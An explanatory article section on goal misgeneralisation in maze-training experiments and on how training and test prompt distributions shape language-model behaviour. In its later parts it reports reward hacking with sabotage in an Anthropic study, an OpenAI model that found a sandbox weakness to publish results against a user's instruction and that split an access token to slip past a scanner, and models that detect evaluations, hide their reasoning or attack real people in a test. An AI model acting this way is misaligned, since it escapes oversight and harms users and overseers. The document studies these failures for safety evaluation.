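|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in a corner | Reach the corner | Fails until α is about 10% | All versions work at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Works from about 1% | Works at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | Fails until α is about 10% | ACCEL works at every positive share with exact regret, but does worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

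ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments even at α = 0.001 per cent, or one distinguishing level in 100,000. With the other combinations, agents misgeneralised once α fell below some threshold. The researchers also checked that these agents were still competent. The agents did well in non-distinguishing levels and earned a high return on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels.

The failure with keys and chests came from the estimate of regret. In training levels with many chests and few keys, collecting every key is sensible. In levels with few chests, the agent should stop collecting keys and open the chests. The agent rarely earned a high return in those levels by chance, so the highest recorded return was far too low and its estimated regret was small. ACCEL then chose the wrong levels to copy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also find in *Improving Regret Approximation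 for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates miss challenging levels, and that larger environments make the problem worse. Their alternative estimate performed better in their experiments.

More training helped domain randomisation only to a limited extent. In the dish environment, training past 200 million steps gradually stopped it from misgeneralising at α = 0.1 per cent. At lower values of α, even 1,500 million steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps because they also evaluated levels, but this doesn't account for a more than sevenfold difference in steps.

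The thresholds depend on how prominent the proxy goal is. In the dish environment, the input to the agent's network repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When the researchers gave each position once, all methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small values of α. This fits Brown and Young's finding that prominent features shape what agents pursue. A share of distinguishing levels that is large enough in one environment may therefore be too small in another. In an earlier test with the video game CoinRun, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, 2 per cent was enough for domain randomisation.

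An agent can also score well on average and still fail in some states. When the researchers moved the cheese around one fixed maze, some agents found it in most positions but missed it in a few.

### Generating levels and rewarding them correctly

The second theorem covers every distribution over the levels that training can produce, but no others. If the program that builds the mazes can only put cheese in the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret in any maze the program can build. In the experiments, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even at α = 0, but only when its changes to the mazes could move the cheese.

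The researchers don't assume that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance, but someone still has to decide which features of a level can vary. An engineer who never thinks of moving the cheese may build a simulator in which it can't move. Varying the cheese's position only slightly can still help. When the cheese could appear only in a small region around the corner, regret-based training in some cases taught the mouse to find it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did poorly for every region size tested.

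Training also needs the correct reward in distinguishing levels, where designers have had the least reason to check it. Suppose engineers wrote the reward code when the cheese was always in the corner, so the code rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese then has no measured regret in any level, so regret-based training won't correct it.

Regret-based training can also amplify rare errors in the reward. Suppose a bug in one of every 10,000 mazes rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. A mouse that correctly goes to the cheese loses at most 0.0001 points on average, so domain randomisation gives it little incentive to change. But its measured regret in the faulty maze can be close to 1, so a regret-based method will repeatedly select that maze and train the mouse to go to the corner there. If the network can't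 learn separate behaviour for the faulty maze, the mouse may start going to the corner in other mazes too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal in these cases as uncertain. Until such methods exist, engineers can manually inspect the levels with the highest estimated regret. These levels are likely to include both distinguishing levels and levels with faulty rewards, and only someone who knows the intended goal can tell them apart.

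## Prompts as starting states for language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning learns from prompts its developers choose, just as the mouse learned from mazes its designers generated. The developers give the model a prompt, let it respond, score the response and adjust the model towards higher scores. Once the model is in use, users and other software supply the prompts, so the start distribution changes.

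### Translating the terms

- The **starting state** is the prompt with everything attached to it: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the files and the tools that the model can call.
- An **action** is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in a coarser description, a whole response.
- The **transition** adds the model's text to the conversation. Users, programs and websites then supply whatever comes back.
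- The **reward** is a grader's score, such as whether a program passes its tests.
- The training start distribution μ is the mix of training prompts, for example 70 per cent chat, 20 per cent mathematics and 10 per cent coding tasks.
- The deployment start distribution ρ is the mix that users and agent systems supply.

Part of the starting state can be hidden from the agent. A coding agent sees the request but not the contents of files it hasn't opened, so two projects that need different repairs can look the same until it reads those files.

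Other differences between training and use affect the dynamics or the reward, not the starting states. The dynamics change when a simulated tool returns different results from the real one, and the reward changes when users value something the grader ignored.

### Why the training mix is a trade-off

The mix of prompts used in training affects what a language model learns, even though the model can distinguish a request for a recipe from a request to repair a server. This is because every prompt adjusts the same parameters, and training stops long before the model has learned the best response to each one.

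Suppose that a single number c determines how readily a model stops to ask for permission. The best setting is 0.2 in chat, where a wrong guess costs little, and 0.8 in agent tasks, where a wrong command can delete files. The loss is the squared distance from the best setting. If agent tasks make up a share w of the prompts, the average loss is

(1 − w)(c − 0.2)² + w(c − 0.8)²,

which is lowest at c = 0.2 + 0.6w. Training with 10 per cent agent tasks gives c = 0.26. If 60 per cent of prompts in use are agent tasks, the average loss is then 0.176, about twice the 0.086 that c = 0.56 would give. But moving c to 0.56 raises the loss in chat from 0.004 to 0.130.

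A model that learned a separate setting for each kind of prompt would avoid this compromise, but its developers would still have to divide a limited training budget between the two kinds.

### Safety training that covered only chat

In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, Anthropic found a gap of this kind. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it in coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

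The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A safety test that drew its prompts from the same chat distribution would have missed the problem.

Three changes helped. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to make the safety-training prompts more varied, which supports the view that narrow coverage was part of the cause. The third was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that environment. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. This third change altered only the starting state, not the rewards.

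### Starting from part of a solution

Some training prompts are too hard to teach the model anything. Many current algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every response gets the same score, the prompt provides no signal. With eight independent responses that each succeed with probability p, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸,

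or about 92 per cent at p = 0.01 and 6 per cent at p = 0.3.

Developers can raise p by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution, much as the reverse curriculum started a robot close to its goal. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) applies this to a model that recommends products. By the end of training, about 55 per cent of the groups in one dataset provided no signal without the partial solutions, compared with about 12 per cent with them. In another dataset, the shares were about 63 and 17 per cent.

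The extra training signal from putting partial solutions in prompts is useful only if the model later succeeds without them, since users don't supply them. *QuestA* (2025) tested this by training two versions of a small model on the same difficult mathematics problems, one with partial solutions in its prompts and one without. When both were tested without partial solutions, the version trained with them did better, whether it had one attempt at each problem or many.

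*QuestA* suggests that training without hints mostly improves performance on problems that are already becoming easier, while the model fails to learn the hardest ones. If so, a prompt's share of the training mix doesn't measure how much it influences the model, because some prompts produce almost no useful updates.

A model trained on prompts that include partial solutions may still fail from the bare prompt, depending partly on where the developers put the partial solution. If they put it at the start of the model's answer, the model can reach the same state in use by writing that opening itself. If they put it in the question as a hint, the model won't see such questions in use, so what it learned has to generalise to questions without hints. Training only from late starting points also gives the model no practice at beginning a solution.

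Methods differ in how much they reveal about the solution. *KnowRL* (2026) describes a move from revealing a fixed proportion of the solution to adapting the amount during training, and from giving the first steps to stating a general idea. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses growing portions of the reference solution. Once the model is given the whole solution, its task is to verify the solution rather than complete it. In the paper's results for adaptive hints, the largest relative gain was 91.3 per cent, but this raised the score to only 1.4. The gains on the other 11 measures ranged from 0.1 to 8.5 per cent.

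A partial solution doesn't have to be the start of the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares three kinds of hint, all used only in training: the start of a program, random tokens throughout it, and complete syntactic units such as a whole loop. The paper notes that random gaps resemble the pretraining of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. For such a model, a program with scattered gaps can be a natural intermediate state.

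### What long runs reach

A short test can miss most of what happens in a long run, even if it starts from the right prompts. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 per cent chance at each step of meeting an obstacle that tempts it to break a rule. It meets at least one in about 1 per cent of 5-step runs and 63 per cent of 500-step runs. The long runs reach states that the short runs rarely do, although both have the same start distribution.

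OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, a user asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack. The project's own instructions said to submit results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

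This model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so the extra length was not the only difference. But OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them better aligned for longer. The company recommends tests that match real use in both distribution and run length. It built new tests from the observed failures, and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use.

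Engineers can save a state from the middle of a long run and start a test there, which can spare them from running the agent for days to reach such states. OpenAI tested its new monitoring system this way, replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything it missed to be of low severity. These replays measure how well the system handles known failures but not how often failures occur in ordinary use.

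### Tests built from real conversations

To estimate how often a new model will misbehave, developers need starting states in roughly their real proportions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took them from conversations with OpenAI's previous models. Their method, **deployment simulation**, works as follows:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
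2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and measure how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare.

This is an excursions objective with the old model as the behaviour policy. A long conversation has more messages to sample, so it gets more weight than a short one. As with the delivery robots, the weights can be wrong once the new model replaces the old one, because users may respond differently to the new model.

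The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared their forecasts with those from "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table's production and simulation columns show cases per 100,000 responses, and the last column shows the percentage of unsafe responses to the challenging prompts.

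| Category and change of model | Production | Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8 → 4.1 |
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6 → 3.9 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0 → 21.0 |

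In the first row, the new model did worse on the challenging prompts but better in use. Neither simulation nor the challenging prompts predicted the increase in sexual content, and only the challenging prompts predicted the rise in harassment. Across 27 comparisons, simulation predicted the right direction of change in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Among the 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7.

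The simple forecast that nothing would change was harder for simulation to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. The team froze the simulation forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but it had improved the method after the model's release, and it corrected errors in the comparison data after seeing the outcomes.

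The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. Any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment, because the prefixes no longer came from an older model. The environment caused most of the largest errors, so the change in starting states mattered less here than the inaccuracy of the simulated environment. Without the environment's effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

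Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a new model may issue a command that nobody ran in the original session. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. To test this on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It initially picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, after the simulator was given the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

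### Rare failures and private data

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million. A 95 per cent chance of finding it requires a sample of about 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous situations and then reweighting the results, as in stratified testing. This doesn't help when a new tool creates situations that appear in no earlier conversation.

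The way people use models also changes over time. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions could explain some of this. The paper concludes that the most recent conversations may be the best source of prefixes.

Privacy restrictions narrow the sample further, because the ChatGPT data covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments, and automatic filters removed identifying details. The forecasts therefore describe this part of the traffic best, and customers outside it may use the model differently.

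Outside researchers face a larger obstacle because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative data is often available only to the company that built the model. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the researchers could pick the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. WildChat is useful for comparing chat models, but it contains little of what agents do today.

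### When a model can recognise the test

If a model can tell test prompts from real ones, it can behave differently on each, so even a perfect test score doesn't limit how badly it could perform in use. The test and deployment distributions then have no starting states in common, so the mismatch ratio is infinite. A recognisable test can still be accurate if the model behaves the same way on both kinds of prompt, so evaluators need to know whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

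Language models can often recognise tests easily. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the runs from each group of conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The model reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it in 62 to 76 per cent of runs in conventional alignment tests, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use. The rates in deployment simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

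Models don't necessarily behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

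Much of the gap seems to be explained by what the models thought the test was for. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. These figures don't establish the cause, because harder cases might also be harder to interpret. But Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt directly. Telling the model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, while naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

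OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use, so the test helped to rank the models even though it predicted the success rate poorly. The comparison covered only six models, and the test cases matched real ones only approximately.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable models changed their behaviour in the more worrying direction. The author, peralice, placed the models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. Peralice calls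 the findings tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

In some evaluations, the newest models think about being tested most of the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Training may contribute to this. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on, even outside alignment tests.

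Counting how often a model mentions a test can understate how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than before. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes.

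Building tests from real conversations removes many, but not all, of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI warns that a simulated tool can give inconsistent answers that reveal the simulation, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep comparing test results with behaviour in use.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would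 harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real.
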